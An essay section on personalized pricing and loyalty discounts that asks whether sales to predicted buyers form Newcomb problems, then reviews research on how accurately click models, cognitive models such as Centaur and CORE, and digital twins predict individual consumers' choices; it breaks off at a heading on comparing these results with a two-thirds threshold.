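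### Discounts from a raised list price

EPIC objects that a store can raise its list price before offering a discount. Spivack agrees that a discount must be from a genuine baseline, a price that the store has recently offered to the public in good faith and for a reasonable time. The FTC's guides on deceptive pricing already treat a discount from a fictitious price as deceptive.

In *Loyalty pricing what shoppers and supermarkets need to know* (2024), Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) reports that it analysed about 50,000 grocery products with lower prices for loyalty members. It found very little evidence that supermarkets had inflated their usual prices, although 55% of shoppers suspected that non-members' prices went up during promotions. Members saved 17% to 25% on average. Food Manufacture's *More than 90% of supermarket loyalty prices offer ‘genuine’ savings* (2024)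 puts the share of products with genuine savings at 92%. The consumer group Which? notes in *Supermarkets urged to widen access to cheaper loyalty prices* that a very limited number of offers had a suspicious pricing pattern and that some products were cheaper at other supermarkets.

This is good evidence against a common suspicion, but it concerns prices that were the same for all members. NRF likewise says that loyalty programs offer "equal terms" to everyone who enrolls, yet it also told a US Senate subcommittee that retailers' data tools can support personalized discounts, according to Chain Drug Review's *NRF defends data-driven pricing and loyalty programs*. *The Loyalty Trap* (2025) calls today's programs "data-harvesting machines", and the data could let a store charge members different prices. Wang and colleagues quote Steve Burd, a former head of the supermarket chain Safeway, who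 expected personalized offers to make shelf prices "pretty irrelevant". If hardly anyone pays the shelf price, investigators who compare it with past shelf prices will learn little about what customers pay.

Even if the list price is genuine, discounts from it don't show that consumers are better off. Suppose the seller with five buyers sets a list price of $10 and sends coupons for $4 off to the second and third buyers and $7 off to the last two. Four of the five get a discount, and the first pays the full $10, so the list price is genuine. But the seller would have charged everyone $6 if it could not tell them apart. Compared with that price, the second and third buyers save nothing, the first pays $4 more, and consumer surplus falls from $6 to $3.

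## Whether a sale to a predicted buyer is a Newcomb problem

The dispute over discounts and lost surplus doesn't depend on Newcomb's problem. Economists were modeling price discrimination long before sellers had machine-learned predictions, and according to the third view most predictive selling is still ordinary price discrimination with better data. If that is right, a buyer needs no special theory of choice and should buy if the good is worth more to him than its price. But if some sales do have Newcomb's structure, he might have a reason to refuse a price he would be glad to pay, and a seller might be able to exploit him for reasoning causally.

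A sale is a Newcomb problem only if the buyer's choice is evidence of what the seller did earlier but not a cause of it. A sale can fail this test because the buyer already knows what the seller did, usually from seeing the price, or because his choice affects how the seller treats him. Neal cites the philosopher José Luis Bermúdez, who examined the real-life situations proposed as Newcomb problems and argued that none of them was one. Predictive offers should be judged individually, however, because they depend on different facts about the buyer.

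| What the offer depends on | Example | What refusing it does |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed traits | A higher price in a wealthy postcode | Loses the purchase and changes nothing else |
| Past purchases | A higher price for someone who paid $10 last time | May lower the next price |
| A prediction of the response to this offer | A discount for subscribers who seem likely to cancel | Loses the purchase, though people known to refuse may get a better offer |
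| A prediction that the seller uses to defeat the buyer | Money in whichever box the buyer seems likely to leave | Avoids an expected loss |

### Prices set from traits and past purchases

Suppose a shop charges $12 in a wealthy postcode and $10 elsewhere. A resident of the wealthy postcode who would pay $14 gains $2 by buying. Refusing wouldn't change the price, and since he has already seen it, refusing wouldn't be evidence of a lower one either. Buying is the rational choice under both causal and evidential decision theory. He might get the lower price by having the order sent to a friend across town, but only because the different address would cause the shop to charge him less.

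When prices depend on past purchases, refusing can be sensible for the same ordinary reason. *Conditioning Prices on Purchase History* (Acquisti and Varian, 2001) models a shop that recognizes returning customers by a cookie, a small file that a website stores in a visitor's browser. Suppose 100 customers each want one unit of a good on each of two visits. Half would pay $10 a unit and half would pay $6, and the good costs nothing to supply. The shop earns $1,200 if it charges everyone $6 and $1,000 if it charges everyone $10. It could instead charge everyone $10 on the first visit, then charge $10 to the customers who bought and $6 to those who refused on the second. If no customer expects this, the shop earns $1,300.

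If every customer anticipates this, those who would pay $10 refuse on the first visit. They lose nothing by refusing, because the good is worth exactly $10 to them, and they gain $4 on the second visit. The shop then sells 100 units at $6 and earns only $600. By Acquisti and Varian's formula, it would earn more than it would at a uniform price of $6 only if more than six in seven of its customers failed to look ahead.

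Acquisti and Varian prove that a shop in this simple model can never gain from far-sighted customers by tying prices to past purchases if it can commit to its prices in advance. The most it can earn that way is the average of what the two uniform prices would earn, which is $1,100 in the example. The result can change if the shop can't commit, if it has competitors, or if it gives returning customers something extra that the keenest ones especially value, such as one-click shopping. None of this involves Newcomb's problem, because the far-sighted customer gives up a purchase today to cause a lower price tomorrow, which is rational under both decision theories.

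### A discount for people who would refuse the full price

The case is harder when a company predicts how someone will respond to the offer itself. Suppose a subscriber values another month of a service at $20. The price is $15, but the company charges $10 to people it predicts would cancel at $15. The table shows what the subscriber gains.

| | The company expects him to pay $15 | The company expects him to cancel at $15 |
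|---|---|---|
| He would pay $15 | Pays $15, gains $5 | Pays $10, gains $10 |
| He would refuse $15 | Cancels, gains $0 | Pays $10, gains $10 |

In either column, being willing to pay $15 is at least as good as being unwilling. But a person who would refuse is more likely to be in the right-hand column. If the company is right with probability p about both kinds of people, someone who would refuse can expect 10p dollars. Someone who would pay can expect 5p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 5p. Being a refuser is therefore better when

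10p > 10 − 5p, or p > 2/3.

At an accuracy of 80%, refusers gain $8 on average and payers gain $6. At 60%, refusers gain $6 and payers gain $7. A smaller discount makes refusing less attractive. If the company took only $1 off, its accuracy would have to exceed 6/7, or about 86%, for refusers to gain more on average than payers.

Accuracy about refusers also matters twice as much as accuracy about payers, whereas in the original problem only the average of the two matters. If the company is right about 90% of refusers and 50% of payers, refusers gain $9 on average and payers gain $7.50. If it is right about 50% of refusers and 90% of payers, refusers gain $5 and payers gain $5.50.

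Now suppose the company quotes him $15. If he refuses, he loses $5 of value and the company doesn't offer a lower price. His position resembles Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. Casper (2020), in *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries*, explains that an agent following either causal or evidential decision theory takes both boxes in that version. Under either theory, the subscriber should likewise pay the $15.

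Casper notes that the transparent version has the same structure as Parfit's hitchhiker, a story about a man stranded in the desert. A driver will take him to town only if she predicts that he will pay her once they arrive. By then he has nothing more to gain by paying, but if he is the kind of person who would keep his money, she leaves him in the desert. The subscriber is in a better position because the hitchhiker has to pay whenever the driver correctly trusts him, while a subscriber who would refuse $15 has to do so only when the company misjudges him and quotes that price, which a perfect predictor would never do.

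The policy that is best to have beforehand can therefore differ from the act that is best once the offer arrives. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, draw this distinction for Newcomb's original problem, where the best policy is to take one box. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, observe that a causal reasoner would pay to commit to one box if he could do so before the predictor examined him. Weber (2016) also compares Newcomb's problem to a commitment problem. The subscriber would similarly pay up to $2 to bind himself to refuse $15 if the company's prediction were 80% accurate and took account of the commitment.

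Functional decision theory goes further and implies that he should refuse $15 even after seeing it, provided the company models his reasoning accurately enough. Neal lists Yudkowsky and Soares among those who would take only one box when both are transparent.

Some causal theorists reach the same answer another way. If a predictor works by simulating the chooser, the chooser can't be sure that he isn't the simulation, and a simulated choice of one box would cause the predictor to supply the million. Cooper and colleagues calculate that with even odds of being real or simulated, a causal reasoner should favor one box by $499,500. The argument is weaker for the subscriber because his possible gain and loss are equal. Assuming that he would otherwise pay the $15, refusing as a simulation saves his real self $5, while refusing as the real subscriber costs him $5. To favor refusing, he would have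 to think himself more likely to be simulated than real, which is hard to believe when the company scores its customers by their payment history.

So the third view is correct about the moment when the subscriber sees the price, but the prediction still gives him a reason to become someone who would refuse, if he can do so in time.

### An offer built to beat the buyer

A seller could also try to profit from the disagreement between the theories. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe an adversarial offer in which a buyer may buy one of two closed boxes for $1, or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what he would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to buy. If she expected him to buy neither, she filled both. He knows these rules, and they both believe she is right 75% of the time.

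A causal reasoner starts from what he believes about a prediction that he can no longer affect. Let p₁ be his probability that she expected him to buy the first box, p₂ the second, and p₀ neither. The first box contains money unless she expected him to buy it, so its chance of being full is p₀ + p₂. The second box's chance is p₀ + p₁. Since p₀, p₁ and p₂ add up to 1,

(p₀ + p₂) + (p₀ + p₁) = 1 + p₀,

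which is at least 1. At least one of the boxes must therefore have an even chance or better of containing $3. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him and costs $1, so he buys it and expects to gain 50 cents or more.

Whichever box he buys, however, the seller probably expected it. Given that he bought it, the chance that it contains money is only 25%. It is worth 75 cents on average, and he loses 25 cents. An evidential reasoner takes this into account and keeps the dollar. If the seller is right with probability p, her average profit on each box she sells is

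$1 − (1 − p) × $3,

which is positive when p is above 2/3. (That this is also the subscriber's threshold is a coincidence.)

A less accurate seller can still profit by putting less money in the boxes. A causal reasoner will buy as long as a full box contains more than $2. A seller who is right 55% of the time profits as long as it contains less than about $2.22. With $2.10 in each full box, she would earn 5.5 cents per sale on average. If the buyer is certain to buy one of the boxes, a random guess would be right half the time, so the seller can profit with any accuracy above 50%.

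The causal reasoner regrets his choice as soon as he has paid, because he now agrees with the seller that his box is probably empty. Oesterheld and Conitzer use this to turn an expected loss into a certain one. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and plans to offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she offers to cancel the sale for 20 cents. The buyer pays because he can't bind himself to decline on Tuesday and expects to buy a box then, losing 25 cents on average. He could have kept all his money by declining both offers.

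### Declining, randomizing and doubting the offer

Declining is the obvious response, but a causal theorist must explain why it is right without giving up the argument for taking both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that the buyer might not settle on a single set of probabilities. If he takes seriously one set on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is, and judges each box by the worse case, neither seems worth $1. He would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, because that pays $1,000 more whatever the probabilities.

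In *More troublesome sequential choices*, Schwarz defends causal decision theory by denying that it should recommend buying either box. In the version he prefers, an option must still look best as a person chooses it. Someone about to buy the first box believes that the money is probably in the second, and someone about to decline believes that both boxes are probably full. No choice passes the test, so Schwarz concludes that the buyer should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer makes a profit. For example, a buyer who is equally likely to end up taking either box finds money at least half the time and gains at least 50 cents on average, while an evidential reasoner gains nothing.

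If the seller can foresee the buyer's final choice, no choice is stable, and Schwarz thinks buying neither box is intuitively better than buying one. This is a reasonable way to save the theory from a bad recommendation, but it makes the buyer's success depend on being unpredictable.

Tossing a coin would make the buyer's choice of box unpredictable, but the seller may still be able to predict that he will toss one, and could leave both boxes empty if she does. A causal reasoner who suspects this might decline to buy. In another version that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe, the seller watches the buyer and removes the money if she sees him choose at random. Tossing a coin would then cause him to lose the money, so he doesn't toss one and again buys a box that is probably empty.

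Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, doubts that such results should decide between theories. He argues that for almost any two theories, one does better on average than the other in some cases, and he describes a series of choices in which evidential reasoners predictably do worse. Oesterheld and Conitzer make the narrower complaint that the causal reasoner in their example loses money he could have kept by walking away, which gives other people an incentive to make him the offer.

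To the objection that such an offer may be impossible in practice, Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that most people are somewhat predictable even when this costs them money. They cite an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly won 61% more often than it lost over about 2.2 million rounds, which means it won about 62% of the rounds that weren't tied. A seller who predicted box choices with the same accuracy would lose money by putting $3 in the boxes but make money by putting in $2.25. However, the program learns from its opponents' earlier moves, and a seller may know much less about a first-time buyer.

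Software can be easier to predict than a human buyer. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a seller who knows a program's code can predict its choices perfectly if the program doesn't use randomness. Neal agrees that a predictor could copy an AI system that runs on an ordinary digital computer and run the copy in the same artificial surroundings. A shopping agent (an AI system that searches, negotiates or buys on a person's behalf) could be vulnerable if a seller obtained a copy and could reproduce what the agent would see. The agent would also have to reason causally in the way the offer exploits.

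People can defend themselves more simply by refusing the offer. The offer works only on a buyer who knows the seller's rule, believes it and buys a box anyway. Anyone who hears that the seller has probably emptied the box they are about to choose has a good reason to leave. If the seller hid the rule, she would be deceiving people about what she was selling, and she could sell empty boxes without predicting anyone's choice.

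### Sellers that only sort people into groups

Many of the pricing tools that the FTC staff examined sort customers into broad groups. Neal argues that this can be enough to create a Newcomb problem, even though it doesn't involve modeling how any one person decides. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a group in which 5% would take one box, and the other 20% belong to a group in which 55% would. A predictor who expects each person to do what most of their group would do correctly predicts about 73% of the people who take one box and 89% of those who take both. If she instead predicts one box for a random 14% of the larger group, she can correctly predict about 77% of each.

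Neal describes how a "resourceful and unscrupulous" predictor could collect the figures. She would falsely tell a sample of people that her predictions were already accurate, then watch what they chose. If their choices made the accuracy she had claimed impossible, she would claim a lower figure to new people, and so on until the claim was true.

Whether someone then faces a Newcomb problem depends on what she knows. If she knows her group and how the predictor treats it, she doesn't face one, for the same reason as the philosophy student who could tell that the opaque box was empty. But if she doesn't know her group, her choice is evidence of which group she is in. The smaller group makes up 20% of the population but 73% of the people who take one box, so someone who takes one box can expect to find it full 77% of the time.

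Neal thinks it is plausible that people wouldn't know which group they belong to if the groups were based on gene variants or brain volume, but implausible if they were based on age, height or birthplace. Shoppers may know just as little about how a retailer has classified them. But most shops have no opaque box. A retailer usually wants buyers to see a discount, because a discount they can't see won't persuade them to buy, and buyers who see it don't need to infer it from their own behavior.

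Even if the terms were hidden, Neal would advise taking both boxes. He supports this with an impersonal version of the problem, in which the predictor gives either everyone or no one the million, depending on what most of the population would do. People who take both boxes therefore always leave with $1,000 more than people who take one. But someone who considers herself typical would still see her choice as evidence of the majority's, so evidential reasoning would favor one box. Similarly, when a seller charges everyone the same price, a shopper who thinks $6 is too much has some evidence that other people do too, and that the seller will therefore have set a lower price, but her own refusal won't lower it.

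Neal extends this reasoning to predictions about individuals based on groups. He argues that taking both boxes would be best if the chooser knew what linked her choice to the prediction, whatever the link was, so it is also best when she doesn't know. Ahmed rejects a similar argument about a gene that influences people's choices. He says a person who doesn't know which variant she has faces a different problem from someone who does, because her choice is evidence of what is in the box only while she doesn't know. The theories still disagree here, but their disagreement affects shoppers only when a seller hides the terms until after they choose.

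Sorting by group causes more trouble for the subscriber's strategy. The calculation that favored refusing $15 assumed that the company was as accurate about him as about other refusers. Neal points out that someone with an unusual characteristic may have reason to doubt that a predictor's general accuracy applies to her. If the company predicts cancellations from how often people log in, a daily user who has resolved to refuse $15 looks the same as the daily users who would pay it. The company will quote him $15, and by refusing he will lose the $5 he would have gained by paying. He would do better to log in less often for a while and remain willing to pay. If the company then offers him $10, he gains $10, and if it doesn't, he can still pay $15 and gain $5.

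## How accurately machines predict individual choices

Suppose that 20 of every 1,000 visitors to a website buy something. A program that predicts that nobody will buy is right 98% of the time but is useless to the seller. Another program picks 100 visitors as likely buyers, and 10 of them buy. It is wrong about the other 90 and about the 10 buyers it missed, so it is right only 90% of the time. But the visitors it picked are five times as likely to buy as the average visitor, which helps the seller decide who should see an offer.

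Overall accuracy is therefore a poor guide, as it was for the company that predicted that every subscriber would renew. An alternative is to calculate accuracy separately for buyers and for everyone else, then average the two. Predicting that nobody buys again then scores only 50%, while picking out the 100 visitors scores about 70%, because it is correct for 50% of buyers and 91% of everyone else. The choice of measure matters most when few people say yes, as is common in advertising. *Selective Test-Time Compute Scaling for Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) lists four datasets in which people clicked on 26%, 17%, 4.5% and 2.5% of the ads.

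### Ranking, calibration and the noise ceiling

Most researchers report how well a program ranks people, using a measure called AUC (area under the curve). *MAC* (2026), a benchmark for predicting purchases that follow an ad click, defines AUC as the share of all possible pairs of one buyer and one non-buyer in which the program gave the buyer the higher score, with ties counting as half. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. A program that predicts that nobody will buy gives everyone the same score, so its AUC is also 0.5.

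AUC is higher than the share of people a program would classify correctly, because comparing two people is easier than judging one alone. If the scores of buyers and non-buyers follow bell curves of equal width, a program with an AUC of 0.73 can correctly classify two-thirds of each group, and one with an AUC of 0.83 can correctly classify three-quarters.

A high AUC can also come from easy comparisons, such as between a daily shopper and someone who never buys anything. To remove these, researchers compute AUC separately for each person and average the results. This shows whether the program can predict which of several items a given person will choose. *EST* (2026), which tests a large model for predicting clicks, notes that this average is a better guide to how a model performs once a company uses it.

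A program can rank visitors correctly and still give them the wrong probabilities. If it doubled every visitor's estimated chance of buying, for example from 2% to 4%, its AUC would stay the same. A program is calibrated if, among the visitors to whom it gives a 10% chance, about 10% buy. The pharmacy deciding whether to send a $2 coupon needs calibrated estimates, since the coupon is profitable only if it raises a customer's chance of buying by enough. *UniCon* (2026), which uses search advertising data from the Chinese delivery company Meituan, measures ranking by AUC and calibration by log loss. Log loss is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the program gave to what happened. It is large when the program gives a high probability to something that doesn't happen.

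People's inconsistency limits all of these measures. If a customer buys ice cream on 70% of her visits, and nothing observable distinguishes those visits from the rest, no program can predict her choice correctly more than 70% of the time. Researchers call this limit a noise ceiling. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (Oh and Gobet, 2026) defines it as the best achievable prediction after allowing for the randomness in people's responses. Researchers can estimate it by asking people the same question twice and checking how often their answers match.

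### Clicks, purchases, willingness to pay and uplift

A seller might want to predict whether someone will click, whether they will buy, the most they would pay, or how much an offer would change their chance of buying (uplift). Clicks and purchases are the easiest to learn to predict because the seller can check each prediction against what happened. The seller can't directly observe willingness to pay or uplift. A customer who buys at $6 would pay at least $6, and one who refuses would pay less, but the seller doesn't learn either customer's exact limit. A shop that sends someone a coupon never sees what that person would have done without it.

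Ordinary sales records can also be misleading. Suppose a toy shop charges $12 in December and sells 500 toys, then charges $8 in January and sells 100. A program that looked only for patterns might predict that higher prices increase sales. Similarly, if a company sends discounts to customers who seem about to leave, then in its records, customers with discounts will leave more often. The usual solution is a randomized experiment, which assigns prices by chance so that the groups differ only in the price they see. But each person still sees only one price, so the experiment measures how similar people respond on average, and the seller has to assume that a particular customer resembles them.

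Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Personalized Policy Learning through Discrete Experimentation* that even large platforms have too few users to test many prices at once or to measure effects precisely in very small groups. They worked with a social media platform that randomly offered users one of four payments, or none, for uploading videos. The trial covered 12.3% of the platform's users for a week in August 2021. When the researchers hid the results for one payment level and predicted its average effect from the others, their method was off by 2.25% on average, compared with 7% to 44% for existing methods. The test did not cover predictions of individual choices, and the payments were rewards rather than prices.

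Zhang and colleagues tabulate eight applied studies of personalized pricing, only two of which checked their results with a second experiment. One of the two is by Dubé and Misra, whose field experiment CCIA cites to support its claim that most customers would pay less under personalized pricing. A second experiment can show that personalized prices raise profit, or that a group buys as often as expected, but not that the seller knew the most any one customer would pay.

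Uplift has the same problem. *UpliftBench* (2026) calls a dataset from the advertising company Criteo the field's largest public randomized trial, with 13.9 million records. The trial randomly assigned 85% of them to the treatment, and about 4.7% led to a visit to the advertiser's site. Purchases were much rarer, at 0.29% according to *A Large-Scale Empirical Comparison of Meta-Learners and Causal Forests* (2026), which leaves them for future work. In a group of 100,000 people from such a trial, the 15,000 untreated people would make about 44 purchases, and chance alone would typically move that number by 6 or 7. If the ads raised purchases by a tenth, the increase would be too small to distinguish from chance.

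Researchers therefore judge uplift models by groups. *CanniUplift* (2026), which studies coupons in online shopping, describes the method. Researchers rank people by predicted uplift, take the top tenth, the top fifth and so on, and in each group compare people who received the offer with people who didn't. The Qini score measures how far the gain exceeds what a random order would give. On a sample of the Criteo data, *UpliftBench* finds that the Qini score and a closely related measure rank 12 methods similarly but far from identically, with a correlation of 0.74. So researchers can disagree about which uplift model is best even with a large randomized trial to test the models on.

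### Results for clicks and purchases

Click prediction is a mature field in which new models improve only slightly on old ones. In *FLMNet*, Wang and Du (2026) compared their models with 17 others on five public benchmarks, and theirs took the top two places. To show where recent gains come from, they cite tests in which other researchers removed a popular training technique from their own models and AUC fell by between 0.0003 and 0.0019. *EST* treats a gain of 0.001 in per-person AUC as significant. A gain of that size corrects the order of about one pair of clicked and unclicked items in 1,000.

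Tests on live traffic also find modest gains. In a seven-day trial in May 2026, the method in *Self-Balancing Gradient Allocation for Heterogeneity-Aware Feature Generation in Click-Through Rate Prediction* (2026) raised the click rate on a large shopping platform by 4.7%. If the starting rate were 2.5%, that would be about one extra click for every 850 items shown. The gain was 9.2% for people the platform had barely encountered and 3.1% for active users. *Building a User Foundation Model for the Open Web* (2026) reports a 2.13% rise in clicks from adding a richer model of each user to an existing ad system. These trials show that better predictions about individuals keep producing more clicks. But because they compare a new predictor with one that was already good, they give little indication of how well either one predicts a given person's choices.

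Past behavior is most useful for prediction when people repeat it. *INTENT* (Kvist, Lidman Hillbom and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark, built from five public datasets of shopping and video viewing, that tests predictions separately for new users, later periods and new items. Much earlier research doesn't clearly separate these cases. According to a survey the paper cites, 77% of recent papers on predicting a user's next item test on each user's last few actions, so a model may have learned from other users' actions that happened after the ones it has to predict.

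In predicting purchases at the clothing retailer H&M, the best of four models scored 3.4 on a scale where 100 means always ranking the customer's next item first. The scoring formula implies that the model ranked the right item in its top ten at most 12% of the time. These results are for known customers buying items the model had seen in training. The score was still twice that of a rule based on popularity and the customer's own past purchases.

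Once new customers had a short history, the same model scored within 4% of its result for known customers. It did much worse on data from after the training period, losing between 25% and 68% of its score, depending on the dataset. A rule that simply predicts the customer's last item again also lost 21% to 64% on three of the datasets. That rule isn't trained, so it can't go out of date, which means that the customers themselves had become harder to predict.

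Predictions were even less accurate for new items. The best model scored zero on them because it could only rank items in its training data. Adding item descriptions helped mainly on a video dataset with rich content. Kvist and colleagues conclude that a user's first choice of a new item cannot be predicted from the user's history. Their models were small and untuned, so larger, tuned models might predict better, especially with outside knowledge about the products.

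In *Large Behavior Model* (2026), Modecrua, Pachtrachai and Kraisingkorn of the AI company Amity trained a language model on the transactions of 1,500 supermarket customers. They tested it with questions such as whether a customer had bought a certain product or would respond to a promotion. It was right 88.7% of the time on average, compared with 80.1% for OpenAI's general-purpose model GPT-5.5.

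This high accuracy came on questions that were easier than predicting choices in a shop. The researchers chose the products that the customer had not bought, whereas a real shopper passes over thousands of products for each one she buys. The model also relied heavily on evidence about the customer's similar purchases. On one set of difficult questions, it did little better than chance without that evidence, but reached about 60% when given the names of similar items and 95.9% when given a single clear line about similarity. Much of its success therefore came from recognizing that people buy the kinds of things they have bought before. In a larger test with 662 customers, training raised accuracy by 15.2 percentage points for purchases but only 2.7 points for promotions.

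Modecrua and colleagues also tested the model on vouchers from the online marketplace Lazada. It predicted who would redeem a voucher with an AUC of 0.827 after training on Lazada's data and 0.772 without that training, so some of what it had learned from Thai grocery shoppers carried over to another kind of shop in other countries. But on data from another marketplace, Shopee, its AUC was only about 0.65, compared with 0.825 for GPT-5.5. On data from China's Tmall, its AUC was 0.619, compared with 0.703 for an older method with hand-built features.

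### Models trained on psychology experiments

Shops record what people do in familiar settings, but psychologists have tried to build models that predict choices more generally. The best known is Centaur, which Marcel Binz and colleagues made by training Meta's language model Llama 3.1 on 10.7 million choices by over 60,000 people in 160 psychology experiments. In many of these experiments, people choose repeatedly between gambles or slot machines and see what they win. Centaur predicted the choices of people who were not in its training data more accurately than models that psychologists had designed for particular experiments.

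Critics doubt that Centaur's accuracy means it understands the choices. It predicts one choice at a time, given all of a person's earlier ones. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) points out that predicting that a person will repeat their previous choice can work reasonably well under these conditions, since it fails only when someone switches. When Centaur generates a whole series of choices by itself, its behavior differs systematically from people's. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur is at best a model of behavior "*sans* cognition".

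A seller doesn't need to care whether a model explains the mind, but shortcuts matter if they fail in new situations. Oh and Gobet tested for this by training 14 smaller models on Centaur's data. When they hid what people had seen in the experiments and what had happened after each choice, the models lost about 76% of what they had learned and did worse than chance. The models must therefore use more than the sequence of past choices. This is decent evidence against the strongest version of the criticism, which rested on tests with only a few experiments.

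The models were less accurate on new experiments. Log loss can be converted into the typical probability a model gave to the choice a person actually made. For the eight models that are easiest to compare, this was 58% to 60% on familiar experiments with new people and 36% to 45% on 18 new experiments. Part of the drop may reflect harder questions, because the experiments differ in how many options they offer. More tellingly, only 3 of the 14 trained models did better on the new experiments than the best ordinary language model in the study, which had no training on psychology data, whereas all 14 did better than it on familiar experiments.

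*Predicting Program Comprehension with Foundation Models of Human Cognition* (Lehmen, Wyrich and colleagues, 2026) tested Centaur in a more distant field, using nine studies of how programmers read code. Centaur was better than Llama 3.1 at predicting what share of programmers would give each answer, which is easier than predicting who would give it.

In October 2026, Binz and his colleague Eric Schulz introduced CORE in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale*. CORE has about 450,000 parameters (the numbers a model adjusts in training), compared with 70 billion for Centaur. Binz and Schulz (2026) trained it on 7,036,442 choices from 137 experiments. The model processes a transcript of the experiment and stores information from it in six layers of memory. Each layer records only what it did not predict, and old memories fade at a rate that depends on the context.

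Binz and Schulz tested the models on 597,873 choices from sessions that they had kept out of CORE's training.

| Model | Total log loss | Loss per choice | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORE | 262,572 | 0.44 | 64% |
| A standard transformer of similar design | 329,043 | 0.55 | 58% |
| Centaur | 389,151 | 0.65 | 52% |

CORE predicted better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 source studies. Centaur was probably at a disadvantage because its training data came from an earlier, narrower collection. The transformer learned from the same experiments as CORE, which makes that comparison fairer, and CORE predicted better in all 62 studies. These predictions are about individuals, but the experiments were familiar and the models had each person's earlier choices, so the task is closer to predicting a regular customer's next order than a stranger's reaction to a new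 offer.

Binz and Schulz also let CORE act as a participant to check whether it showed the effects found in the original experiments. It reproduced 50 of 67. When people choose between a cheaper product and a better one, adding an inferior third option can push them toward the better one, but this was one of the effects CORE did not reproduce.

### Digital twins of named people

In this field, a digital twin is a language model that has information about a particular person and answers questions as that person would. Some companies sell twins as a replacement for customer surveys. Twins are the most direct attempt so far to predict how customers will react to something new.

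Early results were promising. One research team interviewed more than 1,000 Americans for two hours each and built an AI twin of each person from the transcript. On a standard social survey, the twins predicted participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants reproduced them when asked again. Another team built twins from over 500 survey answers per person and reported 72% accuracy, which was 88% of the accuracy people achieved when repeating their own answers. These figures imply that people repeated their answers with about 82% accuracy, which is the noise ceiling for that survey.

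Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, gave the second set of twins a harder test. They invited the same people back for 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether a participant would apply for a certain job or share an article. To measure accuracy, they divided the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's by the range of the scale, then subtracted the result from one. If someone answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.83.

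| What the language model knew | Accuracy | Correlation with people's answers |
|---|---|---|
| No language model; random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Over 500 of the person's answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

A figure like 75% needs a comparison because, as the accuracy column shows, random answers already score 63%. Adding hundreds of facts about a person to their age, income, politics and similar details barely improves accuracy. It did improve the correlation, which measures how well the twins' answers track differences between people, but a correlation of 0.20 accounts for only about 4% of those differences.

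Other researchers' higher correlations don't necessarily conflict with this. Peng and colleagues note that the team using interviews correlated each person's answers with their twin's across questions. Nearly everyone would rather have free delivery than a late parcel, so a twin can do well on that measure without reflecting anything specific to the individual. A seller choosing whom to offer a discount needs to know how people differ on the same question. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) likewise warns that a twin can pass a test at one level and fail at another.

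The twins' answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes and showed more knowledge of such things as fees and surcharges. A seller who relied on them might expect shoppers to notice a hidden fee that most would miss. Like CORE, the twins failed to reproduce some of the ways an extra option changes what people choose. Twins using GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than those using the older GPT-4.1, and those using Centaur did worse. More capable models have come out since, but better reasoning might not help much if the twins' answers are already more rational than those of the people they imitate.

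Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, tested twins on real marketing. They interviewed 293 homeowners about windows and doors, built a twin of each, and asked the homeowners and their twins to judge a manufacturer's mailers, commercials and advertising claims. The twins predicted ratings with an accuracy of about 0.74, compared with about 0.73 for twins that had only demographic facts. When the twins ranked the claims, they put about 67% of pairs in the same order as the person, compared with 63% to 66% for demographic twins. Follow-up questions from an AI interviewer made no clear difference. Adding the person's response to one similar advertisement did improve predicted ratings, which again suggests that repeats are easiest to predict.

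Sellers may not need special interviews to build digital twins. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) reports that twins built from an existing panel survey performed about as well as published twins built from data collected for the purpose. It argues that firms could build them from records they already have from loyalty programs and repeat surveys. If so, many companies could build twins, but these would share the weaknesses Peng and colleagues found.

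### Estimating what people on average would buy

Language models are much better at predicting groups than individuals. Maier, Rismal and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, used 57 surveys in which 9,300 people said how likely they were to buy a new personal care product. The authors work for the consultancy PyMC Labs and Colgate-Palmolive. They gave language models a description of each product and the demographic details of a customer to imitate. The models wrote a short reaction, and a program converted it into a rating from 1 to 5 by comparing it with sample statements.

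Maier and colleagues then compared each product's average rating from the models with its average from people. To find the noise ceiling, they repeatedly split the human respondents into halves and correlated the two halves' averages. The models reached 90% of that ceiling. The models had not been trained on the surveys, so they were predicting ratings for new products.

Without the demographic details, one model matched the overall spread of people's ratings even more closely, but its ability to rank products from good to bad fell to about 50% of the ceiling. The ratings also reflect what people said they would buy, which often differs from what they do buy, and Maier and colleagues did not compare the ratings with sales.

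Researchers can estimate a group's willingness to pay in a similar way. In *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026) gave language models a series of travel choices and used each model's choices to calculate the implied monetary value of each feature. The larger models produced meaningful amounts, but for particular features these differed systematically from average human values in economic research. A seller could use such estimates as a rough guide to a market, but they don't show how much an individual traveler would pay.

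### Comparing the results with the two-thirds threshold

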